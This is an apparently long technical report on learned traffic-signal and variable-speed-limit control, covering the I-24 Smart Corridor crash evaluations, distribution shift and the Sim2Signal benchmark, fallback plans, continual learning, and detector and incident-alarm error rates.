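A better test compares each sign with the traffic that drivers met after passing it. On a four-mile section of the corridor, 276 cameras record the path of every vehicle. Zhang and colleagues used these records from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to reconstruct the trips of virtual vehicles. If a vehicle slowed below 30 mph between two gantries, the gantry it had just passed should have shown 30. A warning was false if a gantry showed 30 but the vehicle never slowed to 40 mph or below before the next gantry.

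| Algorithm | Its input | Data used to grade it | Slowdowns with a correct warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0 percent | 8.0 percent |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Handwritten | Radar | Cameras | 74.4 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Learned | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0 percent | 0.8 percent |

The learned policy cut the share of slowdowns without a proper warning from 25.6 percent under the handwritten rules to 11.4 percent, with no increase in false alarms. The guards did not catch the remaining misses, so a policy can miss one slowdown in nine and still have an override rate of 2 percent.

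The first row shows the danger of testing a controller with its own sensors. A short, sharp slowdown can disappear in the radar's averages, so it is missing from both the controller's input and the test. Camera data cuts the real misses from 11.4 to 6.0 percent, so coarse input also causes nearly half of them. Cameras on the whole corridor would be expensive, so the team suggests estimating finer detail from the radar. *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction* (2026) does this for the I-24 sensors but does not check the corridor-wide results against true speeds.

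The learned policy also responded faster to unexpected congestion, in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the handwritten rules. Reports took more than nine minutes to reach the traffic management centre's database, and some of the centre's staff now treat an unexpected drop in the speed limits as a sign of a crash. Castro and Barbour note that the new software allowed TDOT to cut the activation threshold from 3 minutes to 30 seconds, and the handwritten rules might also have responded faster with the shorter threshold.

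### Three estimates of the effect on crashes

The abstract of the 2025 paper gives a 26 percent reduction in the crash rate, while the body of the paper and the state's final report give 14 percent. Both figures appear to come from the same data, which cover the year before and the year after the signs went live on 20 June 2023. The evaluators counted the signs as active when they showed a speed limit below the maximum. For the year before, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

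| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14 percent |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12 percent |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1 percent |

Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 26 percent. They probably added the 14 percent fall to the 12 percent rise, assuming that crashes in queues would otherwise have increased as much as crashes in free-flowing traffic. Some rise in queue crashes is plausible, because crashes went up by about 19 percent on I-65 and 9 percent on I-40, both nearby. Total crashes on I-24 hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6 percent, so crashes per vehicle fell by 5 or 6 percent.

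Even the 14 percent drop could be due to chance. The rates correspond to about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next, and random variation would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The records are also incomplete. Over five months, the traffic management centre's database contained only 56 percent of the crashes that the cameras detected. The centre logged a larger share of crashes after the launch, which would make the system look slightly worse than it was.

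In the separate University of Tennessee evaluation, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) used crash trends on other Nashville motorways to predict what would have happened on I-24 without the new signs. Over two years, there were 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14.0 percent fewer than the 1,314 predicted. The match with the state's 14 percent is a coincidence, because the state's figure covers all crashes while the signs were active and theirs covers rear-end crashes at all hours. Adding up Gu and Han's severity categories gives about 6 percent fewer crashes overall, close to the per-vehicle figure from the state's data.

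The results on serious injuries are unclear. The text reports an 18.1 percent reduction, but the table lists 34 serious-injury crashes against a predicted 29.3, which would be an increase. The other figures in that row fit only if the count was 24. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) presents 18.1 percent as the reduction in all crashes.

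Secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier crash, probably fell, but estimates of the drop differ. The 2025 paper's monthly rates imply a drop from about 86 to 43 in the first year. Gu and Han count 97 and then 78 for almost the same two years.

### What can be credited to learning

The 14 and 26 percent figures come from a year in which the learned policy ran for only the last 15 weeks. Handwritten rules set the speed limits for most of the remaining time, so neither figure measures the effect of learning. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless credits the 14 percent to the AI-based system in its headline.

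Castro and Barbour also compare each phase of the project with the same months of earlier years.

| Period | Control of the signs | Primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2023 | Before the new decision software | −18 percent | −17 percent |
| September 2023–February 2024 | New software with handwritten rules | −1 percent | 0 |
| March–December 2024 | Learned policy | −16 percent | −23 percent |

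Crashes fell just as much in the first phase, before anyone had deployed the learned policy, so the last two rows are not clear evidence for learning. The phases also cover different seasons, and drivers were still getting used to the signs. The estimated cost of crashes rose by 14 percent under the learned policy, mostly because serious-injury crashes went from 27 to 30, a change too small to mean much.

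Variable speed limits can reduce crashes without machine learning. A Belgian study cited in the 2024 paper found 18 percent fewer injury crashes and 20 percent fewer rear-end collisions. On I-24, lane control signs, which close a lane ahead of a crash, went live at the same time as the speed limits, so Gu and Han evaluate the two together and do not analyze the choice of algorithm. The only direct comparison between the learned policy and the handwritten rules is the warning test, where both processed the same radar data. The test supports the claim that learning improved the warnings, but the signs followed only the learned policy during it, so the effect of better warnings on crashes remains unmeasured.

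The signs may also have worsened congestion. Gu and Han found that it now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they attribute to the system's cautious settings. Median westbound peak-hour delay rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile, but traffic also grew. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses modelling to estimate that speed limits could have removed 1,234 of the 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay on a 5.6-kilometre section over eight congested days. Achieving that would probably require slowing drivers well before a bottleneck, while traffic around them still moved freely, which TDOT's speed-matching requirement discourages.

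The economic case depends mainly on assumptions about rare events such as fatal crashes. The state calculates a return of $4.98 per dollar, valuing each prevented death at $13.2 million and spreading the benefits over 15 years. Gu and Han calculate $1.13 over 10 years with a higher discount rate, and they exclude fatal crashes because there were too few to analyse.

TDOT decided against switching the system off to collect comparison data because that would have deprived drivers of its potential benefits. Alternating the learned policy with the handwritten rules from day to day would avoid this problem, since drivers would have variable limits either way. But crashes are so rare that, by the sample-size formula used earlier for junctions, detecting a fall from 18.4 to 15.8 a month would take about 40 months under each algorithm, or nearly seven years in all. Hard braking, which the cameras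 could measure, would give results much sooner, though researchers would have to show that it predicts crashes on this road. The road is also due to change. The Duck's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes* (2026) reports that the state and a private partner reached commercial close on 30 September on a project to add optional toll lanes to I-24.

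## When real traffic differs from the training conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. For example, the toll lanes planned for Interstate 24 would change traffic on a road whose speed-limit policy was trained in a simulator. The sim-to-real gap is a narrower idea, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator starts to control real traffic.

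Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, call distribution shift a main obstacle to using learned signal control on real streets. A policy trained where most cars travel north-south, for example, will do worse at a junction where most travel east-west. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to each input does not. After a concert, a controller might face queues of 40 cars when it was trained only on queues of up to 20, and more training data can fix that. In concept shift, the same input has a different outcome. Ten waiting cars need a longer green on snow than on a dry road, but a controller that receives only the count cannot tell the two situations apart, however much data it has.

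### Four ways a street differs from a simulator

*Sim2Signal*, a benchmark from September 2026, sorts these differences by where they enter the control loop.

The observation gap affects what the controller measures, and a dead detector is the simplest case. *Sim2Signal* cites a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway loop detectors, in which 25 percent reported no data and the rest missed 29 percent of their measurements on average. Actuated signals still serve the lane because a failed loop normally sends a continuous call. A learned controller that counts vehicles may receive a zero instead, treat the lane as empty and leave its drivers at red. Working sensors can also cause a gap, because video detection reaches only roughly 60 metres. A controller trained on whole queues would then see only about the first eight cars.

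The action gap affects what happens after the controller requests a change. At junctions with countdown displays, a phase change has to wait until the countdown ends. If six cars are waiting on a side street and another arrives every 4 seconds, 16 will be waiting when a change delayed by 40 seconds takes effect.

The transition gap affects how traffic responds to the lights. In *Sim2Signal*'s snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, so the first car in a queue takes about 9 seconds to cover 20 metres instead of 4. They also brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, half the rate that the yellow-time formula assumes. At 30 miles per hour, stopping would then take 240 feet instead of 141. Drivers still travelling at that speed, and between 141 and 240 feet from the line when the light turned yellow, could neither stop before the line nor reach it within the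 3.2-second yellow. Snow can therefore make even the fixed clearance interval too short, whichever controller chooses the phases.

The reward gap affects what counts as success. An agency may want lower emissions, but the simulator in which *Sim2Signal*'s policies train has no emission model. Even when a goal can be measured, the score can reward the wrong behavior. The benchmark's fairness score at first rewarded serving all approaches equally, so a gridlocked policy scored higher than a fair one because it served no approach at all, which counted as equal service. The team had to add a penalty for waiting time.

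### What Sim2Signal found

The benchmark trains policies in one simulator, CityFlow, and tests them in another, SUMO, which stands in for the real world. It covers ten networks of 1 to 16 signals, based on five places in the United States, Germany and China, and simulates only vehicles. The team introduced one gap between training and test conditions at a time, in 33 settings, and tried 18 methods of reducing the resulting loss in performance on two learned controllers.

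Delayed phase changes did the most harm but were the easiest to correct. Two methods that predict the traffic when a change will take effect removed most of the loss, even though they assumed a 20-second delay and the actual delays ran up to 60 seconds. Training with the delay was not enough without prediction. How much the delay matters depends on the junction. In the laboratory test of a commercial controller by Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, each phase change took only about 5 seconds, but a pedestrian clearance of 17 seconds comes close to the benchmark's shortest delay.

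For the observation, transition and reward gaps, no method helped on every network and in every setting. The table gives average travel times in seconds at three single junctions when random errors with a standard deviation of 5 distort the vehicle counts.

| Controller | Bullhead City | Ingolstadt | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, accurate counts | 127 | 36 | 55 |
| Learned, noisy counts, no remedy | 1,107 | 40 | 56 |
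| Learned, trained on randomly corrupted counts | 142 | 95 | 56 |
| Learned, with a network that cleans the counts | 140 | 52 | 56 |
| Max pressure, noisy counts | 130 | 46 | 68 |
| Fixed-time | 183 | 54 | 114 |

In Bullhead City, either remedy raised the number of vehicles the controller let through in an hour from 419 to more than 1,300. In Ingolstadt, the noise had little effect, and training on corrupted counts made the learned controller slower than a fixed plan. An agency that installed a remedy as a precaution could therefore make a junction that was working well worse. Two of the three methods for the reward gap also made the controller perform worse than it did with no remedy. The third could not make it worse because it keeps the original policy as an option.

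Detector failure produced the smallest median loss of the observation settings, and there even the best remedy often made performance worse. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) reported a more hopeful result at one simulated junction. With working detectors, a learned controller had an average travel time of 202 seconds, compared with 300 for actuated control and 341 for fixed timing. Four kinds of detector failure raised the learned controller's average to between 259 and 437 seconds. When its training included simulated failures, the range was 222 to 286. The results probably differ because detector failure worsened this controller's performance much more than that of most controllers in *Sim2Signal*, so training with simulated failures could recover more.

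Handwritten rules also perform worse with bad data. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, detectors on 30 percent of the lanes missed some vehicles. As the share of vehicles they missed rose from 10 to 50 percent, average delay under queue-based max pressure, a handwritten rule, rose from 193.5 to 220.5 seconds.

*Sim2Signal* is a controlled experiment and gives little evidence of how large the gap is on any actual street. Its two simulators agree to within 19 seconds when no gap is present, but two programs with similar assumptions can agree and both be wrong about drivers. Each result comes from one training run, and the scores average the five best evaluations of each remedy. Some remedies train for up to 100 hours in the simulator that stands in for the real world. A city would need 20 weeks to get 100 hours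 of its weekday morning peak, at one hour a day.

### Changed demand and blocked lanes

Demand is the easiest condition to vary in a simulator, and Kwesiga and colleagues used it to test whether varied training helps. They scored the difference between two demand patterns on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They trained one controller on pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. Unlike these controllers, the actuated signals received new settings for every test pattern, an advantage few cities give their signals.

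On a new pattern close to A (0.22), both learned controllers beat actuated control on most movements. On pattern D, which is far from A (0.60), the controller trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound through traffic and left turns. The controller trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements, though its gains on pattern A were slightly smaller for some movements. However, D is only 0.35 from B, so this controller had trained on a fairly similar pattern. The result is a good argument for varied training data, but it doesn't prove that such data prepares a controller for all traffic conditions.

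Another approach is to train a general model that can adapt to a new junction from a small amount of local data. Taschin and colleagues found that MetaLight, the best-known example, had errors of up to 22 percent under some conditions.

Crashes and breakdowns change both the road and the demand. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) simulated two random lane blockages an hour. Drivers learned of them from radio, signs, phones or the queue, and some changed route. The table gives average travel times in seconds, first without incidents and then with them. Greedy control is a handwritten rule that gives the green light to the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

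| Controller | Grid of 16 junctions | Cologne, 3 junctions | Ingolstadt, 21 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 / 214 | 76 / 117 | 295 / 309 |
| Greedy | 145 / 161 | 135 / 158 | 302 / 334 |
| Max pressure | 160 / 182 | 129 / 190 | 551 / 551 |
| Learned, each junction separately | 146 / 192 | 92 / 150 | 243 / 263 |
| Learned, one pressure-based policy | 160 / 187 | 111 / 179 | 285 / 307 |
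| Learned, with regional managers | 216 / 234 | 88 / 127 | 253 / 282 |

On the grid, incidents lengthened trips by 32 percent under the separately trained controllers and by 11 percent under the greedy rule, although the two had been equally fast before. In Ingolstadt, the learned controllers kept their lead. The Cologne figures are weaker evidence about incidents than they look, because fixed timing was already the fastest method there on ordinary days. The figures for the learned controllers also come from each controller's best stretch of training, so they overstate how well it performs.

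In a separate test, policies trained only on normal traffic often handled incidents better than policies whose training included incidents. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the policies trained with incidents overfitted to the particular blockages they saw. Varied training did help in Kwesiga and colleagues' experiment, but a demand pattern shows up in the vehicle counts, whereas the controllers here get no input showing that a lane is blocked. A controller can probably benefit from varied training only if its inputs let it tell the cases apart.

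### Capacity regions

Average travel time is an unreliable way to compare controllers when demand exceeds what one of them can serve. That controller's queues keep growing, so its average depends mainly on how long the simulation runs. Comparing capacity regions, the sets of demand combinations for which each controller keeps queues bounded, avoids this problem.

In a simple example, two one-way streets cross, and each can release 1,800 cars an hour under a continuous green. A 70-second cycle with two 5-second signal changes leaves 60 seconds of green, so the junction can serve at most 1,800 × 60/70, or about 1,543 cars an hour. If each street gets 30 seconds of green, each can serve about 771.

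| Demand on the two streets (cars an hour) | Equal greens | Best split of the same cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 700 and 700 | Queues stay bounded | Queues stay bounded |
| 1,000 and 400 | First queue grows by 229 an hour | Queues stay bounded |
| 1,000 and 800 | Both queues grow | Total queue grows by 257 an hour |

On a graph with one street's demand on each axis, the demand that equal greens can serve fills a square, and the demand that the best green splits can serve fills a larger triangle containing it. A longer cycle loses less time to signal changes and so enlarges the triangle, but only up to a limit. *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks* (2018) explains that no control method can serve demand outside the region set by the network itself.

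No formula gives the region of demands over which a neural network controller keeps queues bounded, so researchers have to map it by simulation. Song, Eder and colleagues did this for three junctions in a row in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026). They trained three kinds of learned controller at a single level of demand, 700 vehicles an hour in each direction, which is close to the most that max pressure could handle. All three controllers kept queues bounded over a substantially larger region than max pressure did.

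This result is the best evidence here that a learned controller can cope with demand it never trained on. It is surprising because max pressure has been proven to have maximum stability. The explanation is probably that the proof assumes roads can hold a queue of any length, while the simulated roads between junctions are finite. The test was also simple, since each road had one lane per direction, nobody turned, and every controller, including max pressure, could act only every 17 seconds.

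Song and colleagues also copied one of the trained policies to a row of 13 junctions. At a spacing of 700 metres, 57 percent of vehicles on the main road drove the whole way without stopping, although the junctions did not communicate.

### Slow drift, sudden change and drivers who respond

Roadworks can close a lane overnight, which changes both the demand and how fast a queue can clear. *Sim2Signal* leaves lane closures to future work. School holidays change traffic just as suddenly, but they recur every year, so a developer can include last year's counts in the training data. The Covid-19 pandemic emptied many streets within days, and few training sets could have prepared a controller for it. Such a collapse is fairly harmless for delay, because minimum green times determine most of the signal timing when demand is below half of capacity. The recovery is riskier, because traffic may return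 at different hours and make different turns.

Slow drift harms performance without causing a single bad day that would alert the operator. If traffic on one movement grows by 1 percent a month, each month looks much like the one before, but after two years the flow is 27 percent higher. The operator therefore has to compare current traffic with the training data rather than with the previous month's traffic.

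A different sort of shift occurs when drivers change route because the signals improved. The street in the earlier before-and-after example has a red light for 40 of every 70 seconds and an average delay of 17.6 seconds. By the same formula, a learned controller that shortens the red to 36 seconds cuts the delay to 14.2 seconds. If the faster trip attracts a seventh more traffic, the delay rises to 15.4 seconds, which cancels about a third of the reduction.

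A controller's timings can draw more cars to a street than it counted there in training. The controller will probably respond with more green, which may attract more drivers until other routes are equally quick. Unlike snow, this change depends on the controller's own decisions. The developer cannot measure the effect from traffic recorded before installation, because drivers chose those routes under the old signals. If the developer later retrains on the new counts, the policy will be fitted to the extra cars as if they were natural demand, and pedestrians crossing that street will wait longer with each round of retraining.

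Traffic researchers knew of this feedback long before learned control. *Joint Optimization of Traffic Signal Control and Vehicle Routing* (2023) cites work on signals and route choice from 1974. *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022) treats signals and drivers as two groups that learn at the same time, with drivers trying to shorten their trips and signals trained to shorten local queues. In a simulated grid with 32 signals, letting both adapt reduced travel times and queues, so the feedback isn't always harmful. But a trial at one junction should also measure the neighbouring streets, and for long enough that drivers have settled into new routes.

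### How an operator could notice a shift

Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, propose a warning measure based on counts that many junctions already collect. It uses GEH, a statistic with which traffic engineers compare two hourly flows, A and B:

GEH = √( 2(A − B)² / (A + B) )

The GEH statistic measures the difference between two hourly traffic volumes, and engineers usually accept a value below 5. If a movement carried 300 cars an hour in the training data and now carries 400, the GEH is 5.3, which counts as a mismatch. Taschin and Tonguz divide an hour into five-minute intervals, check every movement in each, and use the number of mismatches as the distance between two traffic patterns.

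To test the measure, the researchers created 20 traffic patterns with the same 4,000 vehicles but different turns. They tuned each controller to one pattern and tested it on all 20. Travel times rose with distance from the tuned pattern under both actuated and learned control, and distance predicted the increase better for the learned controller. The researchers suggest this is because engineers tune rules to broad traffic patterns, whereas training fits a policy closely to one. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar link between distance and poor performance using another statistic.

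The published distance formula applies the threshold to raw five-minute counts and omits the factor of 2. As written, it would flag a movement with 25 expected cars only if more than 75 arrived, and it would miss a complete closure, because zero cars scores exactly 5 and passes. Converting the counts to hourly rates and restoring the factor of 2 solves this, since 33 or more cars, or 18 or fewer, would then be flagged. But if cars arrive at random, counts that far from 25 occur by chance in about one interval in six. An operator should therefore ignore single alarms and watch whether the daily number of mismatches rises well above its usual level.

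Counts also don't reveal concept shift. On a snowy morning, the usual number of cars may arrive, but each green may clear only half as many. A second check could record how many cars cross per second of green while cars are queued, and compare that with the simulator's figure. A third could track outcomes that matter to the agency, such as the longest wait on each approach, which would also catch problems that nobody anticipated.

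### What the system should fall back to

FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* offers sample requirements that a city can copy into a contract, and they suit a learned controller well. The system must stop adapting when a named detector fails, when the number of failed detectors passes a limit the agency sets, when a communication link fails, or when an operator tells it to. It must also stop during any traffic condition the agency has defined in advance, which could be a high mismatch count. The junction then returns to its time-of-day plans or runs on its own, without disrupting traffic during the switch.

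A fixed-time plan is the better fallback when a junction's detectors are faulty, and actuated control is better when the detectors work but demand is unusual, such as during a diversion around roadworks. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) recommends fixed-time plans with pedestrian recall, which brings up the walk signal every cycle whether or not anyone has pressed the button. This protects pedestrians when the push buttons or cameras are faulty, but the side-street green must be long enough for a full crossing every cycle.

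Switching to a fallback can itself make traffic worse. At the noisy Bullhead City junction, switching to the fixed plan would have cut the average trip from 1,107 to 183 seconds. At the Cologne junction, the same switch would have doubled it from 56 to 114, so a trigger that ignores the size of the harm can do more damage than the fault. The fixed plans also have to be kept current, because a city that stops retiming them once the learned controller is running will find them out of date when it needs them. Switching back and forth is another hazard, as Britain's early traffic-responsive systems showed. A minimum stay in fallback, perhaps an hour, would prevent that.

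When sensors fail, some designers prefer to repair the data and keep using the controller. Li and colleagues use a model to reconstruct missing or corrupted sensor readings before they reach the controller. In simulation, it shortened travel times by an average of 12.75 percent when sensors failed. The team also tried it on an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels disabled. The method relies on a separate monitor to report faults, and the tests assumed that it had already done so. A reconstructed reading is also only an estimate, so a driver may be waiting on a side street that appears empty. The junction should therefore keep a fixed maximum wait that doesn't depend on the estimate.

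### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual* (2026) argues that freezing a policy after training is a mistake wherever the system can still measure its reward and the world is too complex to learn in advance. Traffic seems to meet both conditions. Streets change constantly, so a frozen policy grows more out of date over time.

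Measuring the reward on a street is hard, though. Suppose the reward is minus the number of waiting cars, and the detector in one lane sticks at zero. Cars in that lane no longer count, so the controller gets the highest reward by keeping the lane at red while the real queue grows undetected. A frozen policy would also make mistakes with the faulty reading, but a policy that is still learning would be rewarded for them and repeat them.

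Learning can also erase older skills. A controller that adapts to quiet summer streets may lose its timing for the school run. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes the trade-off between keeping old abilities and gaining new ones as a central problem of continual learning, and notes that results depend heavily on manually chosen settings. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested existing methods on three benchmarks where the system changes over time, and found that they generally failed to respect safety limits and retain earlier skills at the same time. At a junction, fixed guards could enforce the limits on lights and minimum times, but not those on queue length or waiting time.

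Trained controllers can be slow to adapt to new conditions, even when they keep learning. Nguyen and colleagues moved trained controllers into simulated traffic with incidents and let them continue to learn. On the grid, average travel time under the separately trained controllers jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds. It then recovered gradually but stayed erratic over 100 simulated hours, while the other two types got worse with time. In Ingolstadt, the type with regional managers adapted after a training schedule of 1,400 simulated hours, and its travel time settled at 303 seconds, compared with 334 for the greedy rule.

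Most crashes clear long before a controller could learn from them, and ageing is slow enough for a yearly update. The best case for learning on the street is therefore a change that lasts for months, such as major roadworks. Even then, a developer can collect the new counts, retrain the controller in a simulator and install a new frozen version, which is roughly how the I-24 team works. This looks like the better choice for most agencies today, because tests then apply to the version that is running and staff can restore the old version if the new one performs poorly. The tests of each new version should include conditions that the old one handled well, such as a school-term morning, because the latest data would not show whether the controller had become worse at handling them.

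## Detecting vehicles, pedestrians and incidents

Detectors have two uses on the road network. At a signal, a detector helps determine who gets a green light, and the controller acts on its output at once. On a motorway, a detector alerts operators in the traffic management centre to incidents, such as a car stopped in a live lane, and the operators decide what to do. The same camera software can do both jobs, but its errors cause different kinds of harm in each, so good results in one are weak evidence that it is safe to use in the other.

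### Missed and false calls at a signal

Engineers count four types of detection error. A false call registers a road user who is not there, and a missed call is a failure to register one who is present. A stuck-on call continues after the vehicle has left, and a dropped call ends while the vehicle is still waiting.

A false call mostly causes delay. Suppose a main street carries 900 cars an hour in each direction, and a shadow triggers the detector on an empty side street with a 7-second minimum green. The main street stops for about 17 seconds, including both signal changes. The queue formula used earlier gives a delay of about 48 vehicle-seconds in each direction. Ten such calls an hour add half a second to the average driver's delay. They also add ten yellows, each with a small risk of a rear-end crash.

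A missed call can leave someone with no green at all. An actuated signal normally keeps the main street green until a conflicting call arrives, so a cyclist whom the detector misses at two in the morning has to wait for a car to pull up behind. If a car arrives every ten minutes on average, the cyclist's average wait is ten minutes, and most people would cross on red long before that. Because a missed call does much more harm than a false one, engineers should tune a signal's detectors to err towards false calls. They can also set the controller to hold a call until it serves the phase, so that a dropped call does no harm, although a driver who turns right on red then leaves a false call behind.

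Some crossings also use sensors to cancel requests or adjust the crossing time. At Britain's Puffin crossings, a kerbside detector cancels the request if the pedestrian seems to have walked away, so a missed detection can cancel the request of someone still waiting. On the 60-foot crossing described earlier, someone who steps off as the flashing hand appears has 17 seconds before conflicting cars may move. At 2.5 feet per second, that person is still 17.5 feet from the kerb by then. A sensor that can add time helps if it detects them. Missing them does no harm if the sensor can only add time, but a sensor that can also end the crossing early when the road looks empty could release cars towards them.

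### Cameras, radar and buried loops

A loop detects the metal in a vehicle, so darkness, glare and rain have little effect on it. But a bicycle contains little metal, and a loop tuned for cars may not respond to one. The studies described earlier also found that loops often develop faults.

A camera can detect cyclists, pedestrians and cars, but it needs a clear image. In a 2004 evaluation for Utah's transport department, video detection was correct 87 percent of the time by day and at dusk, 81 percent in snow and 73 percent at night. Glare, snow, camera vibration and vehicles blocking one another from view often caused errors. The products tested predate modern neural networks, and newer ones should do better.

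Poor light and bad weather still cause detection errors. In early 2025, researchers tested three commercial camera systems on motorways in Florida. One reported reflections and glare as stopped vehicles so often that 80 percent of its stopped-vehicle alerts were false at night, compared with 49 percent by day. In rain, 42 of its 45 alerts were false. The other two had a smaller share of false alerts at night than by day, so a buyer has to test the particular product in the dark and in the rain.

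Radar doesn't need light, so it has an advantage over cameras at night and in glare. It can still lose a vehicle behind a lorry, and a growing tree can block its view. An inductive loop in good repair is probably the safest choice for detecting cars at night, but a city should compare a new camera with the loops it has, including the broken ones.

An overall accuracy figure can hide failures that affect a small group. If a camera system misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, its accuracy is 99 percent. But if 50 of those pedestrians use wheelchairs and the system misses 20 of them, it detects only 60 percent of wheelchair users. Public test results seldom report wheelchair users separately, and ordinary footage contains too few of them to estimate their miss rate reliably. By the statistical rule used earlier for error-free trials, a city would need about 60 staged crossings by wheelchair users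 without a miss to show that the true miss rate is below 5 percent, and another 60 in darkness. The same holds for children and for cyclists on unusual bicycles.

The test should also count the people the system fails to serve rather than the video frames it gets wrong. The model processes many frames a second, so it corrects a random miss almost immediately. But it can miss a person in a dark coat under a broken street lamp for as long as they stand there.

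### Detectors that are wrong but report themselves healthy

When a signal controller recognises that a detector has failed, it usually switches to recall, which serves the movement that detector covers every cycle. Controllers typically look for detectors that have registered nothing for hours, reported a vehicle continuously for too long, or produced implausibly erratic counts.

A detector can be badly wrong and still pass all three checks. A camera turned slightly by wind may register the neighbouring lane's traffic at a normal rate. A model that finds every car but misses half the cyclists produces a plausible record of activity. A side-street camera that misses 40 percent of drivers after dark still logs enough vehicles to appear to be working, so the controller never starts recall for the drivers the camera misses.

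National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways, uses radar to find stopped vehicles. Between April and August 2022, the radar system met its target of being available 98 percent of the time in four months out of five. Availability measures whether equipment is switched on and free of known faults. When National Highways tested the alerts against camera footage, three quarters of them were false, according to the *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which monitors the company. ORR's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* adds that nothing would alert staff if vegetation grew in front of a radar.

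Engineers need a second source of information to find such errors. They can compare a camera's count with a detector on the road the cars enter next, or compare camera detections of pedestrians with presses of the crossing button. Until the errors are found, the fixed maximum wait described earlier can protect road users. If the signal serves the side street and its crossing every two minutes all night, whether or not anyone has called, and the main street carries 60 cars an hour in each direction, each 29-second stop adds about 7 vehicle-seconds of delay per direction. Over the hour, that averages 3.6 seconds per driver. The maximum wait therefore adds little delay at night, when cameras have the least light.

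### Why most incident alarms can be false

Three numbers describe an incident detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of real incidents that trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of the detector's checks on normal traffic that trigger an alarm. The time to detect is the time from the start of an incident to the alarm.

Suppose a control room has 200 cameras, and software judges an image from each one every minute. That makes 200 × 1,440 = 288,000 judgements a day. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 288 false alarms a day. If 20 incidents occur and the software detects 90 percent of them, operators receive 306 alarms, of which 18, or about 6 percent, are real.

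| Version of the detector | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 288 | 18 | 6 percent |
| Catches every incident | 288 | 20 | 6 percent |
| False alarm rate of 0.01 percent | 29 | 18 | 38 percent |
| False alarm rate of 0.001 percent | 3 | 18 | 86 percent |

Incidents are rare, so the false alarm rate matters far more to operators than the detection rate. A vendor's claim of "99.9 percent accuracy" is compatible with the first row. Buyers should instead ask what share of alarms is false, which National Highways calls the false discovery rate.

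If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in consecutive minutes would cut false alarms to about one every three days, lower the detection rate to 81 percent and delay each alarm by a minute. But errors are rarely independent. Low sun on a lens, for example, lasts for half an hour. If half of all false judgements recur a minute later, about 144 false alarms a day remain.

False alarms were a problem in control rooms long before learned models. A literature review by Caltrans cites a 2012 paper that attributes the limited use of automatic detection in US traffic management centres to false alarms and laborious calibration. It also cites a 2008 paper that describes the same burden on operators in England.

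### The English record on stopped vehicles

England's all-lane-running motorways have no hard shoulder, so a car that breaks down may stop in a live lane. Radars on these roads track moving vehicles and raise an alert when one stops. The record below is for radar, so it does not show how accurate a learned camera model would be. It is still useful because the company publishes its requirements and tests the system on real traffic every year, which few operators of learned detectors do.

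To test the radar on a stretch of motorway, called a scheme, staff review 24 hours of recorded camera footage, note every vehicle that stopped, except those in queues, and check whether the radar raised an alert. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026).

| | Schemes tested | Stopped vehicles detected | Alerts that were false | Average time to detect |
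|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | | At least 80 percent | Under 15 percent | 20 seconds or less |
| 2022 | 17 | 67.5 percent | 74.8 percent | 47.6 seconds |
| 2023 | 21 | 89 percent | 6 percent | 12.2 seconds |
| 2024 | 12 | 86 percent | 6 percent | 12.9 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 | 85 percent | 5 percent | 16.2 seconds |

Detection time matters because traffic keeps arriving. In a lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour, 13 vehicles reach the stopped car in 47.6 seconds, compared with four or five in 16.2 seconds.

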